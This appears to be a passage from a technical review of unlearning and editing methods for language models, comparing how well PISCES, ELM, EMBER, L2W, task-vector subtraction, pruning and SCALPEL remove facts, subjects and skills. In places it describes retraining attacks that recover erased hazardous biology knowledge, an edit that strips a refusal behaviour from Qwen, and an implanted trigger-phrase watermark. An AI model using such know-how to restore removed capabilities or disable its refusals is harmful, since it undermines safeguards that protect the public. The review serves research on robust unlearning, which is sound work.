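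Sondej and colleagues also compared which matrices to update. Updating the second MLP matrix, which ROME and MEMIT edit, disrupted general performance so much that it was better not to update it. Updating the first MLP matrix worked best, or the gating matrix in newer designs. They think this is because only these matrices can switch a neuron off, and retraining can't update the weights of a neuron that never activates. If so, MUDMAN resists retraining partly by making knowledge hard to reach rather than by erasing it.

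*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that masking individual weights also fails to prevent some damage. Each weight's update is an activation multiplied by a gradient, so the damage tends to fall along whole rows and columns of a matrix. When the researchers made a model forget France's capital, masking entire rows and columns filtered out the damage more accurately than masking individual weights.

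### Does localisation help with editing?

All of these methods assume that it helps to know where a model stores the target. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues tested this assumption for causal tracing. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to edit each one at several layers. If tracing were a good guide, edits would have worked best at the layers where it located the fact.

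The tracing results did little to predict whether an edit would succeed. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit. ROME succeeded in almost every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing also added little with other editing methods, or when the goal was to erase a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer. It explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in any of these tests.

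Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. An edit to a layer that doesn't store the fact can therefore succeed while the fact remains stored in other layers.

Guo and colleagues agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to which weights to edit, but found that targeting lookup layers worked well. They fine-tuned only the selected components of three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a false sport. They then retrained each model on the true sports of half these athletes and tested it on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the lost information after edits to components selected by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. After the edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still read almost all the athletes'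 original sports from the early layers.

Editing the lookup layers also worked better than editing random sets of components. However, the relearning test was informative for only one of the tasks, because on the others the models relearned either too easily or hardly at all, whichever components the researchers had edited. There were also only three sports, so a model that knew nothing about an athlete could guess correctly a third of the time. The low recovery may partly reflect false answers that survived retraining rather than the loss of the true ones.

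### Does it help with unlearning?

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about unlearning. Their first experiment used TOFU's invented authors and the NPO loss. They updated only a tenth of the value vectors in the MLP layers, chosen at random or by MemFlex, WAGLE (which penalises interference with the retain set) or activation strength. On both models they tested, random selection best balanced forgetting and retention, though its lead over WAGLE was sometimes small.

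This could simply mean that the selection methods are bad at finding the right weights. To rule that out, the researchers decided in advance where the knowledge would go:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the authors to be retained, using all its weights.
2. They picked a random tenth of the value vectors and taught the model the other authors by training only those.
3. They unlearned these authors by updating either the same vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere.

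Even knowing the exact location did not help. The differences were small across four unlearning methods and two models, and none was statistically significant. The result was similar when the researchers trained the MLP outputs to match those of the model from the first step, which had never seen the forgotten authors.

However, these measurements cover the model's outputs and the signals passing through it, and don't include a relearning test. In the random condition, the vectors trained on information about the authors were frozen, so unlearning did not change them. The information was therefore still in the weights by Deeb and Roger's definition. The experiment shows that changing weights in many different places can hide knowledge equally well, but not that the location makes no difference to removal.

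Other evidence suggests that successful unlearning can leave stored knowledge almost untouched. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) located vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed them. Directly ablating these vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks designed to recover it.

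### A 2026 test with a known location

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on knowledge whose location in the weights was known, and checked whether that knowledge could be recovered afterwards. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Training on a group's details could change only the 5% of eligible weights randomly chosen for that group, while training on ordinary text could change all of them. The people to forget came from three groups and the people to retain from the other three. When the researchers tried 1% or 2% instead, the models failed to memorise enough of the details.

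They then measured how well each unlearning method found the right weights. The location score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight holding the forgotten details shows a stronger sign of unlearning than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison. The oracle is gradient difference applied only to the correct weights. These are the results for email addresses on the larger model:

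| Method | Location score | Forgotten tokens still correct | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.911 | 1.6% | −1.5 |

MemFlex and the oracle look equally good in the last two columns, although MemFlex did no better than chance at finding the weights. They differed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked repeatedly about the forgotten ones. The researchers recovered many email addresses after MemFlex and AlphaEdit, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after the oracle. SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle for phone and driver's licence numbers, but it lowered the larger model's MMLU score by at least 25 points.

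Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. Their experiment lacks one control, which is the oracle's update applied to an equally large random set of weights. Without it, some of the advantage could come from restricting the update to a small set, wherever that set lies. The four studies of localisation differ in exactly these respects:

| Study | True location known | Compared with random weights | Recovery test | Did location help? |
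|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | No | No, with other layers | No | No |
| Guo and colleagues | No, inferred | Yes | Yes, informative on one task | Yes, for lookup layers |
| Lee, Hwang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for the oracle |

Choosing which weights to change made no difference in the two studies that measured only the model's behavior after the change, but it helped in the two that also tried to recover the knowledge. This fits the idea that a developer can suppress an answer by changing weights in many parts of a model, but can remove it only by changing the weights that store it. The decisive experiment would change those weights in one model and an equally large random set in another, then retrain both to try to recover the knowledge.

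Even a clear result would be hard to apply, because the oracle requires a record of which weights store the knowledge. An ordinary model has no such record for virology, and training could have spread that knowledge across weights that also store knowledge of many other subjects.

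## Can an edit erase everything a model knows about a subject?

Nobody can list everything a model has learned about virology or Harry Potter, so erasing a whole subject requires editing something other than individual facts. Four recent methods edit directions in the MLP layers, the model's choice of words, the vectors of individual tokens, or whole components.

### Sparse autoencoders

A neuron's value vector often mixes several subjects, and the knowledge of one subject is usually spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder can split such vectors into cleaner parts. Its encoder turns a vector x into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list as a weighted sum:

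x ≈ m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + …

Each wᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, and mᵢ, its activation, measures how strongly the feature is present in x. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but penalises using many features at once, so only a few features describe each vector, and people can often recognise what a feature stands for. The rebuilt vector is never quite exact, and there may be no feature for a particular subject.

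### PISCES

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, apply sparse autoencoders to a model's weights. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so they reason that an autoencoder trained on the outputs can also split the value vectors. Their method, PISCES, has four steps, shown here for the culture of Greece:

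1. **Find the features.** The editor picks a few typical words, such as "Greek" and "Athens", and software adds their variants. PISCES then converts each feature into scores for every word in the vocabulary and proposes the features with enough of these words at the top or bottom. A person makes the final choice, usually in under a minute. The researchers kept a feature for forms of "Greek" and rejected one that also covered Italians and Egyptians.
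2. **Find the value vectors.** The encoder splits every value vector. PISCES selects those in which a chosen feature's activation is at least a fraction τ of its highest activation in any value vector.
3. **Ablate the features.** In the simplest case, PISCES replaces each of these activations with −μ times the feature's highest activation.
4. **Rebuild the vectors.** The decoder turns the edited lists back into value vectors, which overwrite the originals.

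Each rebuilt vector contains a small error, so PISCES rebuilds only the vectors that matter most to the subject.

The third step reverses a feature's effect, whereas deleting the feature would only require setting its activation to zero. If the highest activation is 3 and μ is 10, the new activation is −30, so a neuron that used to raise the scores of Greek words now lowers them sharply. The researchers tried values of μ from 4 to 50.

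The researchers tested PISCES on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with 11 subjects, including Harry Potter, baseball, guns and uranium. The edited models answered 50 open questions on each subject, as well as questions on similar subjects. To test relearning, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on text that was about the subject but did not contain the answers. The table gives average scores as percentages of the unedited model's score, with Gemma first and Llama second.

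| Method | Erased subject | Similar subjects | MMLU | Erased subject after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 / 24.5 | 38.0 / 58.7 | 56.9 / 92.8 | 52.1 / 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 / 73.6 | 40.1 / 77.2 | 57.0 / 80.7 | 79.5 / 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 / 21.2 | 53.9 / 71.1 | 89.3 / 98.2 | 85.4 / 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 / 8.3 | 77.2 / 86.7 | 92.3 / 99.3 | 79.4 / 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 / 7.7 | 84.1 / 87.6 | 97.2 / 99.4 | 51.5 / 65.4 |

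On Llama, RMU did almost as well as PISCES before retraining, but retraining then restored nearly everything RMU had suppressed. Models edited with PISCES regained less, but still recovered much of what they had lost. For example, Gemma's score on golf fell to 3.8% of its original level after the edit and rose to 76.9% after retraining.

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, retested PISCES on eight of the subjects and added multiple-choice versions of the questions. With settings tuned for open questions, the edited Llama answered 11.0% of the open questions correctly, down from 74.5% before the edit. On the multiple-choice versions, where guessing would score 25%, it scored 76.0%, down from 86.2%. It could still recognise most of the answers it no longer produced. Even settings tuned for multiple choice lowered the multiple-choice score only to 51.5%.

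### ELM

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) describes Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which uses the probabilities the model gives to a text to judge whether the text belongs to the subject, without looking for the subject inside the model. ELM compares the text's probability after a short introduction that presents it as the work of a specialist with its probability after one that presents it as the work of a novice. The more the specialist introduction raises the probability, the more strongly the model associates the text with expertise.

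ELM turns this comparison into a target for every next token t:

P_target(t) ∝ P(t) × (P(t | novice) / P(t | expert))^η

Suppose only two words could come next, a technical term and a vague word, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. With the expert introduction, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and with the novice introduction, they are 0.2 and 0.8. If η is 1, the technical term gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.17 and the vague word gets 0.5 × 0.8/0.4 = 1. After rescaling, the target probabilities are 14% and 86%.

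Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500 in their main experiments. At that strength, a token whose novice-to-expert ratio is 1% lower than another's has its probability cut by a factor of about 150 relative to the other's, so the target can depend almost entirely on which token is most typical of a novice. This may help explain why ELM's answers sometimes go off topic. One edited model, when asked about a protein of the Epstein–Barr virus, moved on to computer viruses and video games.

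The imitation novice substitutes for a filtered reference model. It doesn't require retraining from scratch, but it comes from a model that still has the knowledge, so it may not match a model that never learned the subject.

ELM trains low-rank updates so that the model matches the target on text about the subject and keeps its original probabilities on other text. Smaller models need an additional loss to keep their writing fluent. For Zephyr 7B, the updates have rank 4 and affect only layers 4 to 7. The table shows accuracy before and after ELM on WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions and on MMLU.

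| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 64.4% → 29.7% | 44.3% → 27.2% | 58.5% → 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 71.3% → 32.2% | 46.7% → 27.2% | 63.7% → 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% → 32.7% | 61.8% → 27.5% | 80.8% → 78.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.4% → 32.1% | 54.8% → 28.0% | 77.7% → 75.7% |

RMU did about as well on Zephyr, though the model's text on the erased subjects was much less fluent. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, RMU left the biology score at 46.2% and lowered MMLU further, to 56.5%. Restricting the updates to low rank also limited the drop in MMLU. When the researchers trained the same layers of Zephyr without this restriction, MMLU fell to 45.2%, while the biology score was only about four points lower than with it.

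ELM was less thorough with Harry Potter, reducing Llama 2 7B's score on four-option questions about it from 66.4% to 38.3%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Some knowledge of biology also returned when Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr on the forget set, which raised its score from 29.7% to 42.2%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured a much larger recovery for ELM, but the two tests used different models, subjects and training text.

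### EMBER

PISCES and ELM both leave the embedding matrix unchanged. This is the table where the model looks up a vector for each token before the first layer runs. The vector for "Hogwarts" already contains information that links it to "Dumbledore". Suslik and colleagues suspected that this information helps models relearn an erased subject, and developed EMBER (Embedding Erasure) to remove it.

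EMBER collects the tokens in 300 sentences about the subject and 300 neutral ones. It approximates their embeddings as weighted sums of 100 shared directions for Gemma or 200 for Llama, with each direction contributing to only 1% of the tokens. It keeps the directions that are on average more than twice as strong in tokens found only in the subject's sentences as in tokens found only in the neutral ones. Another language model then checks whether these directions fit the subject, and usually only one to three remain. If s is the part of a token's embedding e that lies along them, the edit is

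e → e − δs

where δ sets the strength. Sparse autoencoders worked much worse here, probably because a vocabulary provides too few examples to train one. An existing autoencoder offered features for magic and witchcraft, while EMBER found a direction shared by names such as Hogwarts and Voldemort.

The researchers tested EMBER, alone and combined with other methods, on 18 subjects. One of those methods, CRISP, fine-tunes a model to suppress the subject's autoencoder features. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

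| Method | Erased subject | Similar subjects | Erased subject after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.4% | 92.4% | – |
| RMU | 22.8% | 78.0% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 81.6% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76.6% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 79.2% | 52% |

Adding EMBER to RMU barely changed how much Llama seemed to have forgotten, but it greatly reduced how much the model recovered after retraining. On Gemma, adding EMBER lowered the score after retraining from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP. The lowest score on Llama after retraining, 35%, came from combining EMBER with a new MLP edit that also uses matrix factorisation. The gains did not fully carry over to open questions, where adding EMBER to RMU or CRISP left accuracy on the erased subject a few points higher than without it, though still far below the original model's.

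Suslik and colleagues conclude that erasure has to reach the embeddings, but one of their control experiments complicates this explanation. They replaced the same tokens' embeddings with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary, which removes everything specific to each token, and Llama still scored 69.6% on the erased subjects. EMBER alone reduced the score to 45.8% even though it leaves part of each embedding in place, so its effect cannot come only from removing information. The likely reason is the size of δ. A δ of 1 subtracts exactly the subject's share of the embedding, but erasure kept improving up to a δ of about 50. At that strength, the edited embedding points strongly away from the subject, much as PISCES's negative activations do, and this may cause errors in the later layers.

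The edit can still separate two uses of a word. After Suslik and colleagues erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model correctly described Prince Harry but could not identify the main character in Harry Potter. The damage was greater for words closer to the erased subject. After they erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could describe the scent of a rose, but it began repeating itself when asked for a romantic film. The edits cover only English tokens, and the researchers expect the subject to remain accessible in other languages.

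### Closing whole components

*From Latents to Wires* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called L2W to switch off entire components of a model. These can be attention heads, single neurons or, in models that route each token to a few of many MLP blocks, individual blocks. The operator describes the target in words, and another language model reads the edited model's answers and marks the first token that reveals the target. L2W scores each component by how strongly it pushes the model towards that token, then tries switching off the highest-scoring ones.

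One round of editing is rarely enough, because other components can produce the same content in another form. When the researchers tried to remove Qwen's statements about its identity, the model stopped calling itself Qwen but began to mention Alibaba, the company that developed it. L2W uses every such answer to choose which components to close next. Once the target content no longer appears, L2W reopens as many components as it can without bringing that content back or lowering performance on ten general tasks.

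Held-out probes, which are not used in closing or reopening components, test whether the target is gone and whether related abilities have survived. For Qwen's identity, L2W closed 115 components and reopened 77 of them, and the model passed all the probes.

However, none of the targets was a body of knowledge. The targets in an image generator were a refusal behaviour and nudity. In language models, they were the models' statements about themselves, a refusal behaviour and an artificial watermark, which made a model give a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appeared. When the researchers implanted the watermark in eight neurons of one layer, L2W removed it by closing one of them. When they spread it over three layers, L2W had to keep 148 components closed, and the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 79.5% to 64.5%. Knowledge of a scientific field is probably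 spread much more widely than the watermark was.

The probes also missed serious damage. After L2W removed the refusal behaviour from Qwen, the model passed all ten general tasks and all ten held-out tasks, but its IFEval score fell by 23 points. The held-out set for statements about identity contained only three questions.

### Where the methods cut and what they cost

| Method | Where it cuts | Work required | Measured damage |
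|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | Selected value vectors in MLP layers | No training for each subject, but needs an autoencoder for every layer | 12% to 16% of accuracy on similar subjects |
| ELM | Low-rank updates to a few early layers | Fine-tuning, with 5 to 10 times the computation of PISCES | About 2 points on MMLU; 29% to 46% of accuracy on similar subjects in the PISCES comparison |
| EMBER | Embeddings of at most 174 tokens | Under 20 seconds for an edit and about 10 minutes of tuning | 3 to 7 points on similar subjects when used alone |
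| L2W | Whole heads, neurons and MLP blocks | Up to 61 rounds of closing and 90 of reopening on language models | From about 1 to 23 points on IFEval |

The computation figure for PISCES excludes training the autoencoders, which takes a lot of computation but is done only once per model. After that, erasing ten subjects takes hardly more computation than erasing one, while with ELM it takes ten times as much. Most of ELM's damage falls on subjects close to the erased one, so ELM would look almost harmless if judged by MMLU alone.

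### Does a subject have a natural boundary?

The autoencoder features that PISCES found for uranium were about nuclear matters in general rather than uranium specifically. After the edit, Gemma kept 36.8% of its original accuracy on uranium, compared with 4.5% on Harry Potter.

Even when the edited features match the subject well, the edit can damage other knowledge. All 17 features for guns were specific to guns and easy to interpret, yet the edit reduced accuracy to 64.5% of its original level on similar subjects and to 84.9% on MMLU. For baseball, with 13 equally well-matched features, accuracy on similar subjects stayed at 94.4% of its original level. These scores also depend on which subjects count as similar, and a language model chose those subjects when it wrote the questions.

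In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the damage at many distances from the target. They took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions, found the 1,000 most closely related Wikipedia articles for each, and generated multiple-choice questions from those articles. For influenza B, the nearest articles cover other flu viruses, those further out cover subjects such as herd immunity, and the furthest have nothing to do with biology. They tested eight unlearning methods, including ELM and RMU, on Llama 3 8B.

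For nearly all the methods, accuracy was lowest near the target and rose gradually with distance from it. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly, while gradient difference caused steep losses at every distance. ELM and RMU each produced almost the same curve on the other models tested, so how far the damage spreads seems to depend more on the method than on how each model organises its knowledge of biology.

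After the edits, accuracy was also much higher on the nearest Wikipedia topics than on the WMDP questions, which Rinberg and colleagues take as a sign that the methods suppress particular wordings. Part of the difference may come from their Wikipedia questions. The correct answer is option C in 44% of them, so a model that knew nothing and always chose C would score 44%, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. The nearest articles can also be poor matches. For example, the article closest to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about an album.

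*PrivUn* (2026) found that making a model forget some people's personal details also damaged related data, but the damage did not follow connections that people would find obvious, such as who knew whom.

Rinberg and colleagues let the user define a subject by supplying a rule for which facts belong to it. Such a rule is easier to write for a fictional world, because names like Hogwarts and Voldemort are rarely used outside it. Virology shares most of its vocabulary and many of its facts with medicine and cell biology, so erasing knowledge of Harry Potter successfully is weak evidence that an edit could remove virology and leave the rest of biology intact.

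## Can an edit remove a skill?

Skills such as arithmetic, coding and translation are harder to target than facts or subjects, because no list of facts covers a skill and most skills lack a distinctive vocabulary like that of Harry Potter. Editors therefore start from examples of the skill in use and look for a weight change that makes the model worse at those examples and at little else.

### Subtracting a task vector

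One early approach makes a model better at a task to find out how to make it worse. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a model on a task and recorded how much each weight changed. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the difference is the task vector:

τ = θ₁ − θ₀

Adding τ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model. To make the model forget the task, they moved the weights in the opposite direction:

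θ_new = θ₀ − λτ

Here λ sets the strength of the edit, and they chose its value on held-out data.

They tried this on CLIP, a family of models that match images to text, with eight tasks that included recognising traffic signs and satellite images. In the largest model, average accuracy on the targeted tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, their test of general image recognition, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the targeted tasks further, to 3.9%, but it also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%.

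"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" also reports subtracting a vector from GPT-2 Large that came from fine-tuning on toxic comments. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A value of 16 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Writing toxic text unprompted is a tendency rather than a skill, so the image tasks are closer to removing a capability.

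A rough calculation suggests when subtraction will spare other tasks. Let A be the task to forget and B another task. For a small λ, subtracting λτ_A changes B's loss by about −λ(τ_A · ∇L_B), where ∇L_B is the gradient of that loss. Training on B moves the weights roughly against this gradient, so the change is roughly proportional to λ(τ_A · τ_B). Forgetting A should therefore harm B if their task vectors point in similar directions, hardly affect it if they are at right angles, and help it if they point in opposite directions. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves a related result for transformers that learn simple two-way classification tasks. In that setting, subtraction can remove one task from a set of tasks that are irrelevant to it or contradict it.

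Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors usually lie almost at right angles to each other. The largest exceptions were pairs of similar tasks, such as two digit-recognition tasks. The near-right angles are weaker evidence for separate skills than they seem, because two random vectors in a space with millions of dimensions are also almost at right angles.

The calculation also holds only for small changes. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) tests greater strengths, using task vectors carried over from one image model to another. At λ = 0.5, subtraction lowered accuracy on the targeted task by 23.0 points and on two control tasks by 1.0 and 1.7 points. At λ = 1, it lowered the target by 35.2 points and the controls by 4.5 and 6.7. Beyond that, the target and the controls declined together. As the target neared complete erasure, its last eight-point drop came with a 25-point drop on one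 control, so weakening a skill does much less damage to other skills than eliminating it.

### Ethos and the damage from subtraction

A model trained on toxic comments learns not only toxicity but also how to write like people in online comment sections, and subtracting the task vector removes some of that general ability too. *Ethos* (Gao, Niu and colleagues, 2024) measured the damage on OPT-1.3B, a language model from Meta. Plain subtraction reduced toxic outputs from 15.5% to 1.0% but raised perplexity from 12.5 to 16.6.

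Ethos tries to subtract only the part of the task vector that is specific to the target. It first splits each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces whose directions are at right angles, using singular value decomposition:

W = UΣVᵀ

It then expresses the fine-tuning change ΔW in the same directions:

S = UᵀΔWV

Each entry of S measures how much fine-tuning changed the matrix along one pair of directions. Ethos sets the small entries to zero, rebuilds the change from the large ones, and subtracts the result. Gao and colleagues assume the small entries reflect general knowledge, which the model already had and fine-tuning would need to change little.

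With Ethos, none of the outputs counted as toxic and perplexity was 12.6. But a version without the filter did almost as well, with 1.0% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 12.7, so the filter can't explain most of the improvement. Both versions also trained the model on non-toxic comments, which plain subtraction did not. Gao and colleagues used the same λ for every method, and plain subtraction did severe damage at values above 0.5, so it might have looked better with a smaller λ. Their experiments covered toxicity, bias and memorised text, so they don't show whether the filter would help remove a skill.

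### Pruning the neurons that matter for code

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, deleted whole neurons and chose coding as the skill to remove. They scored each neuron n by a ratio:

score(n) = I(forget, n) / (I(retain, n) + ε)

I is the neuron's average absolute activation on a dataset, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron gets a high score if it is active on code and mostly inactive on other text. The rule resembles the one in Selective Synaptic Dampening, but uses activations instead of gradients. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the top 2% of neurons, recalculated the scores and repeated the process, because other neurons can take over the function of deleted ones.

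The forget set was code from GitHub, and the retain set was general text with most of the code taken out. Accuracy was the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly. Pruning OPT-6.7B could reduce its accuracy on code by about 35% while reducing its accuracy on general text by 5%. When accuracy on code fell by 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. Separating Python from other programming languages was harder than separating code from ordinary text, presumably because programming languages have so much in common.

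The type of model also mattered. In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, the largest gap between the loss on code and the loss on general text was 59.6 points when Pochinkov and Schoots pruned MLP neurons and 28.4 when they pruned parts of attention heads. In Pythia, a similar model from the research group EleutherAI, the two gaps were almost equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. OPT, unlike Pythia, was trained with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training. The two researchers had expected dropout to spread each skill over more neurons, but skills were easier to separate in the models trained with it. The models also differ in other ways, such as their activation functions, so this comparison can't show that dropout caused the difference.

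Next-token accuracy is a limited measure of what the model has lost. Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether pruning removes knowledge of coding principles or only the ability to handle text formatted like code. They did not test relearning because of the cost of retraining.

### Five attention heads per skill

Bair and colleagues searched for skills in attention heads instead of neurons. They switched off heads by setting their output to zero, and looked for the five whose removal damaged a skill most. The models they tested have between 512 and 1,920 heads. Testing every head to find the first of the five, then repeating the search for each of the other four, takes 5,120 evaluations of Llama 3.1 8B.

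They needed far fewer evaluations because they assumed that only a few heads matter for any one skill and that the effects of removing them roughly add up. They switched off a different small set of heads in each of 100 to 400 trials and recorded the model's score each time. They then fitted the equation

y = β₀ + Φx + noise

where y lists the scores, β₀ is the score of the intact model, and Φ records which heads were off in each trial. Each entry of x estimates the effect of removing one head. The fit includes a penalty that pushes most of these entries to zero. This technique, compressed sensing, recovers a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero.

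The table shows the effect of removing five heads from two models. The general score is the average of four tests of everyday reasoning, reading, science and exam knowledge. The swearing figure is the number of swear words in the model's answers to 12 prompts, as a percentage of the original number.

| Skill | Llama 3.1 8B | Change in general score | Qwen 2.5 7B | Change in general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
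| Maths word problems | 78.5% → 37.8% | −1.0 | 82.6% → 22.1% | −1.0 |
| Coding | 58.4% → 46.7% | −0.7 | 37.6% → 2.7% | −3.7 |
| Rhyming | 65.5% → 47.2% | −2.7 | 38.9% → 11.2% | −3.6 |
| Swearing | 100% → 20.0% | −0.5 | 100% → 38.8% | −0.3 |

Removing five random heads from Llama lowered its score on the word problems by only about six points. Removing the five maths heads also lowered its score by 60 points on plain arithmetic, a test that was not used to identify them. The losses were selective as measured by the general score, but that score is an average and can hide larger losses on individual tests. For example, removing Qwen's coding heads lowered its score on HellaSwag, the test of everyday reasoning, by nine points.

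Only Qwen's coding skill fell close to zero, and removing more heads had less and less effect. Two heads accounted for most of Llama's loss on word problems, about 35 points. Earlier research found that one of these heads mostly attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Removing them may therefore stop the numbers from reaching the weights that do the calculation, while leaving those weights unchanged. When Bair and colleagues instead kept the task-specific heads and switched off most of the others, the model performed poorly, so these heads are necessary for the skill but not enough on their own.

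Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models confine skills to fewer heads, which would make frontier models easier to edit, but their results are mixed. Removing five maths heads lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 23 points, but the 7-billion-parameter model's by 60.

### A head for multiple-choice questions

Other heads mattered for almost everything. Removing one head from the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered maths scores by 81 points, code scores by 63 and the general score by 38. The model repeated sentences or wrote the same function for every coding problem. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and excluded them from the results for individual skills.

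They also looked for heads for hazardous knowledge, using the WMDP questions. Removing the five best candidates from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its biology score only from 72.5% to 72.0%. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, removing one head lowered the biology score from 64.5% to about 23%, just below the 25% expected from guessing. This hardly affected the model's maths, coding or everyday reasoning.

Editing the same head also lowered MMLU to about chance, so the effect was not specific to dangerous biology. MMLU and WMDP cover different subjects but use the same four-option format. Bair and colleagues suggest that the head helps the smaller model answer multiple-choice questions about knowledge, whatever the subject. Someone who tested only WMDP and a few general skills could mistake a lost ability to answer multiple-choice questions for lost knowledge of biology.

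### SCALPEL

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) argue in *SCALPEL* that it is a mistake to look for neurons or heads dedicated to a single skill, because a skill can involve many components, each of which may also serve other skills. SCALPEL instead trains a rank-2 update to each of the attention and MLP matrices in every layer, so each update acts along only two directions.

The training data for a skill consist of prompts with one right and one wrong answer. For example, the prompt might ask for the French word for "cat", with "chat" as the right answer and "chien" (dog) as the wrong one. Training lowers the loss

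L = log p(right) − log p(wrong)

where p is the probability the model gives to each answer. The aim is to make the two equally likely. A second term keeps the update's output small on general text, so that the model handles such text much as before. Two further terms keep the weights of the update small and push many of them towards zero.

Fu and colleagues applied the method to 24 tasks on Llama 3.2 1B. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the examples, and the researchers removed the unsuitable ones by hand. The main measure was how often the model preferred the right answer to the wrong one. They also measured perplexity on general text, which was 11.1 before any edit, and an overall score for answers the model wrote itself on all 24 tasks, which was 0.497. These are some of the results:

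| Task | Right answer preferred | Perplexity after | Overall score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 82.5% → 57.5% | 11.1 | 0.513 |
| Mathematical computation | 100% → 0% | 11.1 | 0.516 |
| Logical reasoning | 93.9% → 51.5% | 11.3 | 0.460 |
| Common sense | 94.9% → 56.4% | 12.4 | 0.379 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1% → 24.1% | 17.2 | 0.426 |
| Language understanding | 100% → 96.7% | 13.6 | 0.477 |
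| Language generation | 100% → 77.8% | 50.6 | 0.415 |

The method worked best on translation. The model largely lost its preference for the right word, while perplexity and the overall score were no worse than before. Language understanding barely changed, even though the edit raised perplexity by more than two points. The edit did even worse on language generation. The model still preferred the right answer in more than three-quarters of cases, and its perplexity on general text more than quadrupled. Fu and colleagues explain that skills like these are harder to isolate because they rely on broad circuitry that many other skills share.

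The SCALPEL paper compares its method with eight others that identify important components, adding noise to the components each of the eight picked. In one test, the model had to work out that if Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice hands over a book, the recipient is Bob. SCALPEL lowered accuracy on this task by 43 points and left perplexity at 11.2. Adding noise to the components selected by causal tracing lowered accuracy by 38 points but raised perplexity to 104. The comparison was fairly easy for SCALPEL to win, since adding noise is a crude way to edit a model and none of the eight was an unlearning method such as RMU.

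Fu and colleagues also conclude that skills occupy only a few dimensions, because rank-2 updates generally worked better than rank-8 ones, but their results don't show this. On common sense, for example, rank 2 lowered accuracy by 21 points and rank 8 by only 3. A rank-8 update can reproduce any rank-2 update exactly, so the difference must come from the training rather than from capacity. SCALPEL multiplies each update by 16 divided by its rank, so if the researchers kept the 16 fixed, they scaled rank-8 updates by only a quarter as much as rank-2 ones. Even when a rank-2 update does remove a skill, the skill may not occupy few dimensions, because a change in two directions can disrupt a skill that depends on thousands.

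### Does losing a preference mean losing the skill?

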